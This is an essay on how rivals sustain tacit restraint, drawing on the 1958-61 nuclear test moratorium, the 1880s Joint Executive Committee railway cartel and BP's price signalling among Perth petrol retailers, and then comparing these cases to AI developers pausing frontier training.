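| 30 August 1961 | Soviet Union announces that it will resume | 51 |
| 1 September 1961 | First Soviet test | 53 |
| 15 September 1961 | First American test, underground | 67 |
| 25 April 1962 | First American test in the atmosphere | 289 |

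The Americans could therefore respond with their own tests within two weeks, but only underground. They did not resume atmospheric tests, which the Soviet Union was already conducting, for almost eight months, partly because President Kennedy hesitated to add to the fallout and partly because they were unprepared. In March 1962 Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections, since the other side could prepare in secret and gain from a long series of tests.

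Axelrod wrote that arms control agreements are stable only if each side can detect violations before they add up to an advantage that retaliation cannot undo. Under the moratorium, each side could detect large tests in time, but not the preparations for them. The three governments' 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations without inspecting the others' territory. It left underground testing legal, and France did not sign it.

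### When a railway cartel's price wars began

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried freight, mostly grain, from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. The railways had openly agreed on rates and on how to share the traffic, so their restraint was not tacit. But courts would not enforce the agreement, so the members had to police it themselves. Economists have studied the cartel closely because its weekly records show when this policing failed.

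The committee collected figures on how much each railway carried and shared them with the members. A member could see that it had lost traffic, but not whether a rival had secretly offered shippers a discount. Members punished suspected discounting with price wars, which hurt every railway, and after each war they tried to restore the official rates.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railways switched between collusion and price wars. Porter rejected the alternative that they behaved the same way throughout, with prices and quantities moving only because demand and other conditions did. The cartel therefore broke down and recovered several times.

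Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, used the same cartel to compare two explanations of why price wars start. Green and Porter attribute them to firms' inability to tell a rival's cheating from bad luck, and Rotemberg and Saloner to booms, which make cheating more profitable. Ellison found some support for Green and Porter. If AI developers resemble the railways, ambiguous evidence about a rival may therefore endanger a lull more than a sudden rise in the stakes. But some support from one cartel is weak evidence for this, and the two causes can operate together.

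Ice closed the Great Lakes to shipping each winter, so the railways could also foresee that boats would start competing with them for grain in spring. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, a working paper on the cartel, found that members were more likely to lower their rates as the opening of the lakes approached. This fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory that restraint weakens when firms expect business to decline. But a price cut need not mean the cartel had broken down, because even one that worked perfectly might have lowered its official rate at that time of year.

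Unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new railways also led to lower rates. Unusually cheap shipping on the lakes and canals helps to explain when the cartel was unstable, so firms outside the agreement seem to have weakened it.

Debt may have mattered as well. *The JEC Revisited* argues that firms with large debts are less likely to sustain a cartel. It compares the railways, which had borrowed heavily, with a cartel of express delivery companies whose members were all creditors. The express cartel had no breakdowns in the same period. The two cartels may have differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if the argument is right, AI developers that borrow to build data centres will find it harder to hold back than those that use their own money or sell shares.

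### How BP taught its rivals a pattern in Perth

Petrol prices in Perth, Western Australia, used to move in uneven cycles. They jumped by about 11 cents a litre, then fell as retailers undercut one another day by day. When the price came close to the wholesale cost, a retailer raised it again. Retailers showed restraint by raising prices together and then undercutting one another only by small, regular amounts. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) traces how this restraint developed, using 1.6 million daily prices from 687 petrol stations.

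BP was the largest retailer, with 22 per cent of the stations. Caltex and the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths each had between 14 and 16 per cent, and the rest belonged mostly to independent retailers.

A government scheme called Fuelwatch was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also let each retailer see exactly what all the others were charging. Since 2001 every retailer has had to submit its prices for the next day by two in the afternoon. The government publishes them half an hour later, and they apply for 24 hours from six the next morning. A retailer that cut its price had the advantage for one day, because its rivals saw the cut the afternoon before, too late to change their own prices for that day but in time to match it on the next.

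BP restarted the price cycle three times after outside shocks disrupted it, most recently in April 2009, after oil prices rose and crashed. BP then took more than three years to teach its rivals a more profitable version.

| Period | What BP did | What its rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2009 | Raised prices on Wednesdays | Followed on Thursdays |
| August to November 2009 | Kept to Wednesdays | Caltex moved to Fridays, and the others followed |
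| December 2009 to February 2010 | Moved to Fridays too | The cycle became unstable, with a price war between BP and Caltex |
| One week in March 2010 | Raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday, none on Wednesday | Began raising prices together on Thursdays the next week |
| One week about ten weeks later | Skipped Wednesday again, as a test | Caltex raised prices on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday |
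| 2011 to mid-2012 | Skipped Wednesday in five more weeks and led with fewer and fewer stations | Coles and Woolworths raised prices on Thursday without BP's lead in the first two tests |
| From August 2012 | Stopped leading | All raised prices on Thursdays at the same time |

Raising prices first put BP at a disadvantage. When its rivals moved their price rises to Fridays in 2009, BP's petrol cost 10 to 15 per cent more than theirs for two days of every week, and BP accepted this for four months. Later it signalled by raising prices first at only a small group of stations, and from 2011 it changed the group every four weeks so that no station became known for high prices.

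From March 2010, BP also led its rivals towards cutting prices by exactly two cents a day between the weekly increases. Prices then fell 12 cents a week whatever the starting price, so when BP raised the Thursday price a little, margins rose on every other day too. Byrne and de Roos suggest that the retailers used such rules, even though they could see all their rivals' prices, because simple rules are easy to teach and make departures easy to recognise.

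Perth's average margins doubled after March 2010, from 4.9 to 10 cents a litre. Some of the increase reflected a national trend. Relative to other Australian cities, Perth's margins rose by 1 to 3.5 cents (19 to 64 per cent), depending on the period and method.

A station could gain by undercutting its rivals, but only briefly. Byrne and de Roos cite an estimate that a station's daily sales rise by about 20 per cent for every 1 per cent it cuts from its price. Suppose a station charges 150 cents a litre on a Thursday, with a margin of 17 cents. If it charges 2 cents less, its margin falls to 15 cents but it sells about 27 per cent more, so its profit for the day rises by about 12 per cent, or 2 cents for each litre it would otherwise have sold. If rivals respond by abandoning the pattern, and margins fall by even 1 cent, the station loses its gain within two days.

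*Learning to coordinate* (Rahman, 2016), a commentary on an early version of the study, describes the threat of price wars as an implicit part of the arrangement. The retailers rarely needed that threat. After BP stopped leading, they sometimes misjudged the Thursday price, but a station that had gone 2 cents too high usually cut its price by 4 cents on Friday and rejoined the pattern, while its rivals went on as before. Despite these errors, Thursday margins rose from about 16 to 19 cents between August 2012 and January 2015.

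The pattern was still stable when the data ended, so the case shows how restraint can begin but not what ends it. Byrne and de Roos also can't rule out that the retailers talked privately, but they think the rivals' gradual and uneven adoption of the pattern suggests that BP communicated through its prices.

Other cities had more trouble. In UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne says that a similar dispute in Melbourne lasted most of five years. Retailers there could change prices during the day, which let them respond faster but did not help them agree on a pattern, because they fought over who would have to move first and for how many hours. The abstract of *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers who went through three years of bargaining and several price wars before they settled on a stable way of signalling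 to one another.

### AI developers beside the four cases

| Case | What rivals could see | Speed of punishment | Parties | Did a defector's gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Front | Most shooting, but not plans for raids | Seconds to days | Two to four battalions in each place | Not for long, because both armies replaced their losses |
| Test moratorium | Large tests, but few preparations | Two weeks underground, almost eight months in the atmosphere | Three, with France outside | Yes, because test results stay useful |
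| Railway cartel | Traffic, but not secret discounts | Probably weeks | A handful, with lake shipping outside | No, only until rivals cut their rates |
| Perth petrol | Every price, every day | One day | Four large retailers and many small ones | No, only until the next day |
| AI developers | Released models, but little internal work | Weeks to restart training, months to improve released models | About five at or near the frontier, with others not far behind | Often, until rivals copy the work or catch up |

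Of the four cases, the test moratorium is the most like AI because it is the only one in which a defector could do most of the work in secret, keep what it learned and leave its rivals months behind in one important respect. An AI developer could similarly reserve chips, prepare data and assign staff before starting a training run that others might notice. In both cases, the participants also relied on public statements with vague conditions while outsiders kept advancing.

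But developers are worse placed than the governments were in two respects. A developer can finish training a model and tell nobody, whereas a country cannot hide a large nuclear explosion. The governments could also negotiate openly throughout the lull, which American developers can do only at some legal risk. On the other hand, the governments were military enemies in the middle of a crisis over Berlin, and AI companies have less reason to expect the worst of one another. Fallout harmed people everywhere, but a government did not expect its next test to destroy everything it had, whereas some developers fear their next model might do that.

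Perth is a better guide to how restraint might start. Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining resembles BP's Wednesday increases. In both cases, one company went first and accepted a loss that its rivals could see. But BP found out within a day or two whether the others had followed, and could try again the next week. It had about 170 weeks of practice between April 2009 and August 2012. If AI developers make one comparable decision every three months, the same number of attempts would take them more than 40 years.

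The railway cartel's members had an explicit agreement, regular reports and years of experience, and they still fought price wars, probably in part because they could not tell cheating from bad luck. AI developers have none of these advantages, and their evidence about one another is at least as ambiguous. A breakdown among developers would also be harder to repair, because the railways could raise their rates again but developers cannot undo the research they do during a race.

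The trenches are the weakest of these comparisons, particularly if Gelman is right that soldiers had little reason to shoot. They do offer one parallel, since investors or governments could press AI developers to abandon restraint as headquarters pressed the soldiers. But the soldiers' restraint was visible to the enemy and hidden from their own commanders, whereas a company's directors usually know much more about its training runs than its rivals do. Executives who wanted to hold back would therefore find it hard to deceive their own board.
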